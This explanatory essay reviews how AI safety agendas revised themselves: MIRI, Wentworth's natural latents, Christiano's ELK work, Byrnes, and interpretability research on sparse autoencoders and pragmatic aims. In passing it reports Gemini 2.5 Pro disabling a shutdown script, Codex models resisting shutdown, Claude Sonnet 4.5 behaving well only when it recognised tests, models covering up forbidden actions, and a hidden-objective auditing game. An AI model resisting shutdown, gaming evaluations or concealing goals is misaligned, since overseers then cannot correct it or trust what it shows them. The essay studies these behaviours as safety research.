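Many readers admired MIRI's frankness. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum called its turn to policy humble and timely, and one thought it must have been painful for people who had devoted their lives to a technical solution. This fits Ebersole and colleagues' finding that people think better of researchers who admit a failure. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that since he had failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares did, the least he could do was update his views.

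When the blogger Scott Alexander was choosing AI grants, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of its better-connected rivals. He reports in *Book Review* that MIRI answered "moral clarity". MIRI was arguing from the firmness of its conclusion, which would have made less sense in 2013, when it was asking people to pay for research.

Some critics think MIRI changed too much. One forum commenter predicted that it would fail in politics and discourage useful technical work. In *More Was Possible*, Collier complains instead that Yudkowsky and Soares have reached the same conclusions as before, even though AI now works quite differently from anything Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. She thinks training on human writing might give models human values. The complaints are compatible because the commenter was writing about MIRI's methods and Collier about its claims.

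A MIRI employee replied to Collier that the argument never depended on how people would build AI, and that the problem is worse now that developers grow systems they don't understand. If the argument holds for every kind of AI, its supporters had no need to revise it when neural networks became dominant. But then the success of neural networks can't have confirmed it either, and a figure as high as 99.5% needs support from facts about the systems people are building.

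Former staff have criticised the secrecy. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI until 2017, wrote in 2021 that she and her colleagues had been told not even to ask one another what they were working on. Secrecy may have kept dangerous ideas from spreading, but it also meant fewer people could notice a mistake before 2020.

Donors have had doubts for longer. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of MIRI and declined to recommend it. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that grew out of GiveWell, became a major supporter and gave $4.38 million in 2020 alone, but its funding was never a simple endorsement of MIRI's claims. It made its first large grant in 2016 despite strong reservations about the research.

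During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a forum reader asked which past projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. An employee cited agent foundations and the book as successes, and defended a large research push as the right bet even though it had produced essentially nothing. The employee also thought MIRI's internal estimates of its projects' chances had been well calibrated, but gave no figures. MIRI would have answered the question much better by publishing those estimates alongside the results.

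MIRI hoped to raise $6 million and received $3.4 million, of which $1.6 million was matching money from a single fund. This was its first fundraiser in six years, so the shortfall could reflect doubts about the new strategy or lost contact with old donors.

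## How have theoretical alignment agendas revised themselves?

MIRI did not publish its estimates of its projects' chances of success, but some other theorists have published theirs. John Wentworth, who works mostly with David Lorell, posted a dated account of his plan every year from 2021 to 2025. Paul Christiano has worked on three problems in turn and publicly explained each. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make a brain-like AI safe, reviews his work most years and has kept the same account of the danger since 2019.

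### Wentworth's plan

*The Plan* (2023) is the fullest statement of Wentworth's agenda. Researchers would first learn enough about abstraction to read an AI's internal concepts reliably. They would then look for a suitable goal among those concepts and make the AI pursue it. Wentworth calls this last step "retargeting the search". It assumes that a capable AI contains a general problem-solving process that takes a goal as an input, so researchers could change the goal without changing the rest.

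An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail, as "tree" leaves out the position of every leaf. Wentworth thinks many abstractions are natural, meaning that very different minds would arrive at them if they learned from the same environment. If he is right, many of an AI's concepts will match human ones. Otherwise, researchers may misinterpret a goal they find inside the AI.

He also wants a concept's definition to still work when someone tries hard to exploit it. In *The Plan* he imagines engineers who ensure that a device's stray radio signal has zero correlation with its secrets. An adversary could still use a subtler statistical pattern. If a secret number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the signal is its square, the correlation is zero, but anyone who picks up the signal knows whether the number is 0. Mutual information avoids this problem because it measures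 every kind of statistical dependence.

### Natural latents

Wentworth's best candidate for such a definition is the natural latent, which he and Lorell worked out in 2023. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of a system. A summary Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ) (mediation)

Λ = *f*(*X*₁) = *g*(*X*₂) (redundancy)

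Mediation means that once Λ is known, neither part gives any more information about the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

Suppose a mint makes two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that does so 70% of the time. Ann tosses a coin of unknown kind 100 times, and then Ben tosses the same coin 100 times. The kind of coin is very nearly a natural latent. Once the kind is known, Ann's results don't help predict Ben's. Either of them can also identify the kind by checking whether most of their own tosses were heads, with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of error. Ann's exact number of heads fails the redundancy condition, because Ben can't work it out from his own tosses. If they toss the coin only once each, the kind fails too, because a single toss identifies it correctly only 70% of the time.

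The two conditions are useful because a short proof shows that two minds can translate between their summaries of a system if both summaries meet them. Suppose another mind summarises the system with Γ, which also meets the mediation condition. Then *f*(*X*₁) and *g*(*X*₂) are independent given Γ, but they are also always equal, since both equal Λ. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Γ determines Λ. If Γ also meets the redundancy condition, the same argument shows that Λ determines Γ.

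*The Plan* (2025), the latest of the five posts, applies the idea to a gas in a box. Collisions amplify any uncertainty about the molecules, so after a short time only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help predict what the gas will do. An alien or a superintelligence would have to use the same summary.

The proof assumes that both minds make the same predictions about the system. It doesn't show where a neural network stores a natural latent, or whether human values are natural latents. A reader of the 2025 post objected that "love" and "humour" may depend on how human minds are built, in which case an AI might have no matching concept for researchers to find.

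### Checking Wentworth's forecasts

In 2021 Wentworth planned to clear up basic confusions about agency and then build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. The table shows how later posts changed the plan.

| Year | Kept | Dropped or changed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | First version | First version | Human-level AI in 10–15 years |
| 2022 | Theory before engineering | Human values as the default goal for an AI | 20–30% chance of human-level AI in about five years |
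| 2023 | Goal chosen from the AI's own concepts | Presented the plan as one route among many | Abstraction will be an obstacle on most routes |
| 2024 | The 2023 plan | Hope that the field would soon settle on a shared approach | Chance of a good outcome below 50%; self-improving AI in about ten years, or in two or three |
| 2025 | The 2023 plan | Natural latents as the main focus | No new odds or dates |

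Wentworth's 2022 change is the best candidate for a core revision. He decided that the right alignment target depends on which goals an AI's internal language can easily express, and that researchers would have to find this out empirically. On this view, an AI that accepts correction might be a better target than one that acts on human values.

Wentworth has reported several missed targets. He had hoped to have efficient ways to calculate natural abstractions in simulated worlds by mid-2022, but attempts in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, basically failed. He had more success with a small network that generates handwritten digits. In late 2023 he and Lorell tried to build an image editor that could change natural latents inside a larger network, for example to move one person's head. After three or four months it did not work well, and they had learned so little that Wentworth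 called the project "a pretty major mistake".

In 2022 Wentworth warned that if theory advanced faster than expected and practice more slowly, the theory might be losing touch with reality. He wasn't yet worried, because the gap was small. Two years later a reader quoted the warning and asked how practice was going. Wentworth replied that it had been about as hard as he expected since then. The reader could ask only because the old post was still available, but Wentworth had never said how large a gap would make him change course, so the exchange didn't settle whether he should.

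He also estimated in 2024 that he and Lorell needed to become three to four times as productive to be on track. The 2025 post doesn't report whether they did. One commenter thought their progress fell well short of what the estimate required, and compared the pair to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples to a general theory.

In another forecast from 2024, Wentworth's median guess was that people were too excited about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If so, he thought a slump in AI was likely within about a year. Suppose, using invented figures, that he gave 0.7 to "too excited", 0.6 to a slump in that case, and no chance to a slump otherwise. When no slump came, his credence in "too excited" should have fallen to 0.28/(0.28 + 0.30), or 0.48. A miss like this should have shifted his view towards the shorter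 dates, but the 2025 post doesn't mention it.

Wentworth's estimate of the odds of success has changed less dramatically. At the end of 2024 he wrote that the probability of a good outcome was "definitely below 50% now", which implied that it had once been higher. His reason, which others could check, was that alignment researchers had not converged on a common approach as he had expected. His record is good evidence that he reports failures but weaker evidence for the plan. Work on the theory has solved some of its mathematical problems, such as how to handle approximation, but has not yet produced a tool that works on a large network.

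### Christiano's three problems

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. His first well-known proposal, iterated amplification, was a way to train an AI on tasks too hard for a person to judge. A person answers questions, and a model learns to imitate her. She then takes harder questions, splits each into parts, gives the parts to copies of the model and combines their answers. A new model learns to imitate the person and the copies working together, and the process repeats. If she always splits a question into ten parts, the fourth model imitates the combined work of 1,111 people (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000). Christiano hoped that each model would be trustworthy because it had learned only from people helped by trustworthy models.

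The obstacle was that a model might learn something no such team could discover. In 2018 Christiano described an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can follow. People can either approve the design without understanding it or reject it and give up whatever the AI could have done for them.

In late 2021 ARC turned this obstacle into a problem of its own, called eliciting latent knowledge. Its researchers imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI might know that the diamond was gone even though everything looked normal to a human. The researchers want to train a reporter, an extra part of the AI that answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" The reporter could learn to say what the AI knows or what a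 human watching the camera would believe. Both strategies give the same answers in every case that humans can label correctly, so ordinary training can't distinguish between them.

This problem included the old one. Amplification became one possible way to solve it, since a large enough team of people and models might discover whatever the AI knew. ARC's counterexample was that training might give the AI knowledge in a form that no human-style investigation would reach. According to Wentworth, he and Christiano were working on roughly the same problem by early 2022. They had reached it from different directions, which is modest evidence that the problem is real. ARC invited proposals from the public, received 197 and awarded $274,000, but nobody solved the problem.

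ARC's researchers could refute a proposal by describing one plausible case in which it fails. In November 2022 they published work on a third problem, heuristic arguments, which fall short of proof but still support a numerical estimate. The basic rule of these arguments is to assume that two things are independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. For example, a number near *n* is prime with a probability of about 1/ln *n*. If whether *n* is prime were independent of whether *n* + 2 is prime, there would be about 6,250 pairs of primes two apart below one million. But *n* + 2 is odd whenever *n* is, and accounting for this and for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on raises the estimate to about 8,250, compared with a true count of 8,169.

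ARC hoped to explain in this way why the camera normally shows a diamond. If it showed a diamond for a different reason, such as a picture in front of the lens, the explanation would no longer apply, and the AI's overseers could raise an alarm without translating the AI's knowledge into human terms. This problem covers only part of the previous one, because the overseers wouldn't learn from an alarm what had gone wrong. Lakatos criticised Carnap's successive problems for drifting away from the original one, and this criticism has some force here. But heuristic arguments could also help with a danger outside the vault problem, by estimating the chance of a catastrophic action too rare to appear in any test.

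ARC's later work is easier to test. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways of estimating how often small language models produce very rare outputs. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal numbers, which were closer to ARC's theory, did better than simple sampling but worse than methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the output. In 2025 ARC adopted the more specific aim of estimating a network's average behaviour from its structure at least as well as running it on random inputs would with the same amount of computing. Anyone can check whether a method does this. Christiano's sequence therefore looks more progressive at its end than in the middle, though ARC still has to show that its methods work on the largest models.

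By November 2026 Christiano had joined OpenAI's board while heading ARC. Speaking as a private citizen to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He expected fixing known faults in training to help for the next few generations of models, but he thought no current approach was more likely than not to keep a superintelligence under human control. As Patel summarises it, Christiano hopes that AIs will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving AI.

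If an AI proposes a way to align its successors and no person can follow the argument, people will face the same choice as in Christiano's 2018 particle accelerator example, but with more at stake. His three research problems were all attempts to avoid that choice.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. This suggests that Christiano has changed his methods and dates far more than his account of the danger. His Mathematical Olympiad forecast had underestimated how fast AI would progress, so someone who learned from that error would move towards earlier dates.

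### What could have changed Byrnes's mind?

In December 2026 Byrnes (2026), in *My AGI safety research*, introduced his account of the danger as "copied from last year, with minor updates". The year before, *My AGI safety research* (2025) had also described it as unchanged since 2019, when alignment was his hobby. The 2025 review sets it out in five claims:

1. Human intelligence comes mainly from one fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's outer layer.
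2. This algorithm differs from large language models and is more powerful.
3. Nobody knows how it works today.
4. Someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or invent something similar.
5. AI with broadly human abilities, and then superintelligence, will follow.

Language models have improved enormously since 2019, but that progress could not have disproved most of these claims. The first is about brains. The third will stay true until somebody makes the discovery, the fourth has no deadline, and the fifth describes what would happen after a discovery that nobody has made yet.

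The second claim, that language models would stay well below the best human thinkers, is more vulnerable to recent evidence. Braverman (2026) notes in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that AI systems have now proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Suppose a reader had a credence of 0.8 in the claim, and thought such a proof by 2026 had a 5% chance if the claim was true and a 30% chance if it was false. Her credence should fall to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.06), or 0.4. A defender of Byrnes could reply that mathematics is unusually easy for these models because a computer can check each proof, which gives them endless practice. If that raises the 5% to 20%, her credence falls only to 0.73.

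Both replies are reasonable in hindsight. If Byrnes had listed in 2019 which achievements would count against his second claim, readers could now check the list. A model that equalled every human scientist wouldn't strictly refute the claim, since the brain's algorithm might be even more powerful. But it would remove much of the reason to worry about that algorithm first.

An unchanged core commitment is evidence of insight when it survives results that could have contradicted it, especially if a rival view did worse. Byrnes's claim that the brain's algorithm is different and more powerful has survived partly because it is compatible with language models becoming very good. The claim could still be true, and there is a practical case for working on it. *My research agenda and work*, by a researcher who expects developers to extend language models with continuous learning, still treats Byrnes's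 scenario as one that could overtake that approach. A donor who gives the scenario a 15% chance might reasonably fund work on it because few other people are doing any, but seven years without revision is not a reason for her to raise that estimate.

Byrnes has changed what he works on within this core. In 2024 he worked mainly on neuroscience and thought he had made large progress on how drives such as compassion might work in the brain. He then saw diminishing returns and spent 2025 applying what he knew to alignment. That work felt to him like wading through waist-deep mud, and he kept a list of things he had learned to keep his spirits up. Moving from an enjoyable problem to a harder and more important one suggests good judgement. But he compiled the list himself, and learning a great deal about a danger doesn't show that it will occur.

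### Theory when proofs are cheap

AI's success in mathematics in 2026 hasn't clearly changed any of these plans. Wentworth's 2025 post came before the most striking results. Byrnes published his latest review after them and kept his account of the danger. Christiano has become more alarmed, but the short-term worry he described in November was that AI is automating AI research. Mowshowitz quotes him calling that research "increasingly automated" already.

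Wentworth had partly prepared for the change. In *The Plan* he wrote that if powerful AI is close, he will have to hand some of the work to AI, but that human understanding will probably remain the main limit, because someone has to tell real progress from plausible rubbish. Natural latents are evidence for this view, because the proof about two minds takes only a few lines and the hard part was finding conditions worth proving something about. Braverman similarly urges mathematicians to decide what they want mathematics to become rather than wait to see what happens to it.

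ARC's aim of beating random sampling depends less on human judgement. If an AI system invents a better way to estimate how often a network will misbehave, researchers can compare the method's estimates with what the network does, even if they don't yet understand why it works. For very rare misbehaviour they would still need the theory, because a one-in-a-billion event would usually not appear in a million test runs.

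## Was the turn in interpretability research progress or retreat?

Interpretability researchers try to explain what an AI model computes by examining its internal workings. They can experiment on models that already exist, so there is far more evidence about their revisions than about MIRI's or the theorists'. Since 2020 they have changed their account of how networks store concepts and replaced their main tool. Two leading teams have also moved away from the field's original aim of understanding a whole network.

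### Three claims from 2020

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims about neural networks:

1. Features are the basic units of a network. Each is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and people can understand it.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Most of their evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They found a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a different angle. When they rotated a picture of a curve, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the next one started. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their account of the circuit, and it behaved much like the original. If the account had been badly wrong, this would probably have failed.

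Olah and colleagues called the claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists kept two of Schwann's claims and rejected the third.

Olah and colleagues also found a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons are a problem because if two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 connections. The researchers suspected that networks spread each feature over many neurons to fit more features in, and called this superposition.

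### More features than neurons

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can do this. In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), a toy network squeezes a list of features *f* into a shorter list *x* and then tries to recover them:

*x* = *Wf*, *f*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*x* + *b*).

*W* and *b* are numbers the network learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two features share one neuron, with *W* = (1, −1) and *b* = 0. If only the first feature is active, *x* is 1, *W*ᵀ*x* is (1, −1), and ReLU turns this into (1, 0), which is correct. If only the second is active, *x* is −1 and the network correctly returns (0, 1). If both are active, they cancel and the network returns (0, 0).

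The network makes this mistake on one in 10,000 inputs when each feature is independently active 1% of the time, and on a quarter of inputs when each is active half the time, so sharing does almost no harm when features are rare. Elhage and colleagues found that trained toy networks switch abruptly to sharing as features become rarer, but warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

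If large models also work this way, researchers can't find the features by examining neurons one at a time. The first of the 2020 claims could still hold, because it was about directions, and a neuron is only one possible direction. Researchers gave up the supporting assumption that most of the important directions would be neurons. They then needed another way to find the right directions, since a layer has a limited number of neurons but an unlimited number of directions.

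### How a sparse autoencoder works

From 2023 the favourite method was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. They record a layer's activations, *x*, while the model reads a large amount of text. An encoder turns each *x* into a much longer list, *z*, whose entries researchers call latents. A decoder then tries to rebuild *x* from *z*:

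*z* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), *x̂* = *W*ₔ*z* + *b*ₔ.

Here σ sets negative or very small values to zero. Each latent has its own direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents. In the version Google DeepMind used, training adjusts both parts to minimise

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (number of latents that are not zero).

The first term is the squared error in the rebuilt activations. The second adds a fixed penalty, *λ*, for every latent in use, so using a latent lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than *λ*. Researchers hoped that the loss would be lowest when the latents matched the model's own features, because only a few of those are active at once. Researchers then look at the passages that activate each latent and label it with a description such as "mentions of living rooms".

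The loss *L* does not reward latents for being understandable to people or used by the model, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean a better explanation. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) warned early on that when researchers replaced one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agreed but guessed that SAEs could still be useful.

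### The tests of 2025

Google DeepMind's team had made scaling SAEs to larger models one of its two main goals. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of different kinds. Some used unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings meant to trick a model into complying). Others only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

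Smith and colleagues expected a probe that used a few SAE latents to do better on the unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe, which reads all the raw activations. With fewer and more meaningful inputs, it should have been less likely to learn accidental patterns. But the linear probe did better, scoring above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. This score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes that used a single latent couldn't fit the training prompts, and probes with about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

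Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task they picked the method that did best on practice data, first from ordinary methods alone and then with SAE probes added. In the second round they picked an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no overall advantage when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled. They often did worse than a simple linear method when the test examples differed from the training examples, such as by being in another language.

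These researchers weren't hoping for this result. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, written by the team behind the 113-task study, says "we really wanted SAEs to win!" Promising results kept disappearing when the team found a stronger method to compare against. But the two studies shared two authors, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, and relied mainly on the same model, so they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

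Smith and colleagues thought no single negative result was decisive, but other groups had also reported that SAEs did poorly at steering models and removing dangerous knowledge from them. Suppose a researcher began with a credence of 0.7 that SAEs were a big step forward, and thought each of these four results was twice as likely if they weren't. If the results are independent, her credence should fall to 0.13. If they overlap so much that they count as only two independent results, it should fall to 0.37. Either way, she has a good reason to spend less time on SAEs, which is what DeepMind's team decided to do.

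The tests didn't identify what had gone wrong. Smith and colleagues suggested that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, that their SAEs may have learned those concepts badly, or that SAEs may capture accidental patterns as readily as real ones. The linear probe's success fits the 2020 claim that concepts correspond to directions, but the SAEs failed to find those directions without labelled examples.

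That failure matters because labels aren't always available. Plumbline's researchers, for example, have no genuine cases of a hidden goal to train on. SAEs can still help people notice things they weren't looking for. Smith and colleagues found a latent that responded to question marks and realised that only their harmless prompts contained questions. They fixed this before training any of the probes, so the competing method benefited from the SAEs. But Kantamneni and colleagues showed that simpler methods can find similar flaws.

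A better test of discovery is the blind game in Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives*. One team trained a model with a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three of the four found the objective, using methods that included SAEs. However, the investigators also received some of the training data, which contained obviously suspicious documents, so part of their success may have come from searching the text.

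### Tracing individual answers

Anthropic's researchers developed the method further instead of setting it aside. In March 2025 they published attribution graphs, which trace how a model's features combine to produce a particular answer. They trained a variant of the SAE to imitate the computation between layers rather than only reconstruct activations. They could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later ones, drop the weak connections and draw the rest as a graph.

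"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tested its attribution graphs by changing features inside the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas led it to answer "Austin". When the researchers swapped in features for California, it answered "Sacramento". They also set out to show that the model doesn't plan its rhymes, but found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before it began the line. When they suppressed that feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

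This work changed the method but kept the first two claims of 2020. Its results also contradicted what the researchers expected about rhymes, so they weren't simply reading their assumptions into the graphs. But they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each graph explains only one of the network's answers.

### Two changes of aim

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that DeepMind's team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress with proxy tasks, which can be tested on today's models and on which results should improve only if researchers are getting closer to the real goal. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had made "significant tactical errors"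 in 2024 by working to improve SAE reconstruction scores without knowing what a better score would let anyone do.

Nanda and colleagues' main example came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on existing tests because it recognised them as tests. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, using a simple technique known as steering, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better. Subtracting the direction might itself have made the model behave worse, but Nanda and colleagues doubt that it did.

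They also recommend trying the easiest method first. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This explanation doesn't cover every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

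A year later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly tried to fully understand how models work by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic science on how models think and generalise.

Lindsey gave different reasons from Nanda. Recent models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read the written reasoning may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so. On this account, Lindsey's team changed its aim because its existing skills had become more urgently needed, whereas DeepMind's team emphasised what had failed.

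Lindsey's first reason also weakens part of the pragmatic case. Nanda and colleagues praised written reasoning as a convenient and powerful source of evidence, and it was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, reading their written reasoning will fail more often, and researchers will need better ways to read activations. Nanda and colleagues did call such ways of reading activations a high priority, so Lindsey's point affects their choice of tools more than their aim.

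### What each revision predicted and kept

The revisions differ a good deal by Lakatos's standard of new predictions that sometimes come true.

| Revision | What changed | Prediction that could fail | What it kept | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 2022 | Claim | Networks pack rare features into shared neurons | Features as directions | Clear in toy networks, disputed in real ones |
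| SAEs, from 2023 | Method | Probes with a few latents cope better with unfamiliar data | Features and circuits | Mostly failed, but useful for discovery |
| Attribution graphs, 2025 | Method | Changing a feature changes the answer as the graph implies | Features and circuits | Confirmed in published cases, for a minority of prompts |
| Pragmatic vision, 2025 | Aim and method | Set separately for each project | Features as directions, SAEs for discovery | Useful in audits, with no comparison against the older aim |
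| Anthropic's priorities, 2026 | Aim | The work helps safety within 18 months | SAEs and some basic science | Too early to judge |

DeepMind's response to the SAE tests is the clearest example of learning. The researchers had a definite expectation, reported that it was wrong, and moved their effort elsewhere without redefining success. The example would be even stronger if they had published the expectation before the result.

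The pragmatic vision is harder to test. Nanda and colleagues knew about the Sonnet 4.5 result when they wrote it, so that result can't count as a new prediction. Their approach sets a deadline for each project, usually about two weeks, but none for deciding whether the approach itself is working. Later work suggests that a team can change its aim and still improve its tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading the concepts a model uses partway through its reasoning, and judged it by how reliably it revealed those concepts. Anthropic also continued to use SAEs, which a June 2026 update called "a valuable tool".

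### Was superposition a mistake?

Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 claims, now thinks the field took a wrong turn in response to superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that he and Olah misread their main example. They had seen a car feature apparently spread across unrelated dog neurons and assumed that later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network reads that combination. He blames the messy late layers of InceptionV1 on flaws in its design. In a network without those flaws, but with the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

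Cammarata reports similar results for language models. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a public language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function in each direction of activation, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. If he is right, researchers could study networks directly, without first using SAEs to untangle them.

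These figures depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, and a generous judge can connect almost any two meanings. But his explanation implies that a neuron's meanings grow out of one another during training. One neuron, for instance, first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Researchers can test the explanation by checking whether other neurons also pass through related meanings as they develop. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, which has an interest in good news about the field.

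testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, cites a further result from Goodfire, that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raises its prediction loss by only 2.9%. The writer thinks at least some of this work will carry over to the leading companies' models, but nobody outside those companies can check. The idea of superposition has meanwhile developed into a mathematical theory of how many features a layer can store and recover, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews. That theory can be correct about what networks are able to do even if Cammarata is right about what real ones usually do.

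His results also change how to interpret the negative tests of SAEs. SAEs were one method for reaching the old goal, so their failure was evidence that the goal was out of reach only if no better method existed. If most neurons were readable all along, researchers were right to stop relying on SAEs but lowered the goal too soon.

### The argument over giving up

Evidence can show that a goal would take too much effort or that a less ambitious one would be enough, even though it can't refute the goal itself. Nanda and colleagues make both arguments, saying that near-complete reverse-engineering still looks far out of reach and that the safe development of advanced AI doesn't require it. They answer "Maybe?" to the question of whether they are just giving up, and agree that in a strict sense they are giving up on near-complete reverse-engineering, but not on safety.

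Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for saying so openly, since "most people pivot quietly". Hendrycks had left interpretability out of a list of research priorities in 2021 and thought the outcome was "entirely foreseeable". He thought the field had followed Olah for too long, and that the change was right but late. That would make the change evidence of honesty more than of foresight.

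Richard Ngo was more worried about the change itself. He thought that researchers who ask how their work will pay off within ten years are unlikely to make the deepest discoveries, and pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of theirs. He wrote that "everyone sure seems to have given up". Another commenter replied that many people really do think a series of partial measures can greatly reduce the risk, and that most progress happens that way. Nanda and colleagues accept that some of the field should do open-ended research, but think too many researchers already prefer it.

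*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that if researchers have to beat simpler methods on a measured task, the work that scores well will survive whether or not it explains anything. One of its examples is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic uses to translate Claude's activations into readable text. The translation may be fluent but describe thoughts the model never had. Proxy tasks can guard against this if they test explanations, as the blind auditing game did, but someone has to know the right answer in advance.

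The two arguments for the lower goal don't have equal support. The tests of 2025 are good evidence that SAEs would not lead to complete understanding, and weaker evidence that nothing else will. They are little evidence on whether partial understanding will be enough for more capable models. A probe that catches one known kind of deception is useful even if nobody understands the rest of the network, but anyone who wants to show that a model has no hidden goal has to rule out one in the parts nobody understands.

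Lowering the goal therefore matters most to people whose plans depended on the old one. Wentworth's plan requires researchers to read an AI's internal goals reliably, and partial tools may not be enough for that. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The team may reach that goal sooner by focusing on monitoring, as it now does, than it would have by seeking a complete account of the network. But some problems would still go undetected, and a developer deciding whether to release a model would need to know which kinds.

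## Is revising a safety pledge like revising a belief?

Several AI companies have promised to hold back a model if they can't make it safe enough. When they revise such a promise, they often describe the change as learning, as a researcher might describe dropping a claim. The comparison is only partly right, because some good reasons to change a belief don't justify changing a promise.

Suppose a woman believes it will rain on Saturday and has promised to help a friend move house that day. She should drop the belief if the forecast changes, but she should still help her friend if she gets a better invitation. Her promise was useful because her friend could count on her without knowing what other invitations she might get.

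Promises do depend on beliefs, though. She may have promised because she thought she would be fit enough to carry furniture. If she hurts her back on Wednesday, most people would excuse her, but they would expect her to call her friend that day and not on Saturday morning.

### Why good plans fall apart

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when people make it but not when they have to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in 1977, using a flood plain as one example. Suppose some families would gain £3 million in total from living by a river instead of on a hill. Floods would do £15 million of damage to their houses, and a barrier to prevent this would cost taxpayers £10 million. The best outcome is for everyone to stay on the hill, so the government announces that it will never build a barrier.

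If the families believe the announcement, they stay on the hill and nobody loses anything. If they don't, they build by the river, and the government builds a £10 million barrier to prevent £15 million of damage. The families gain £3 million and taxpayers lose £10 million, so the country is £7 million worse off. The government learned nothing new about floods. It broke its word because that was the best choice it had left once the families had built by the river, and they built there because they correctly predicted that it would.

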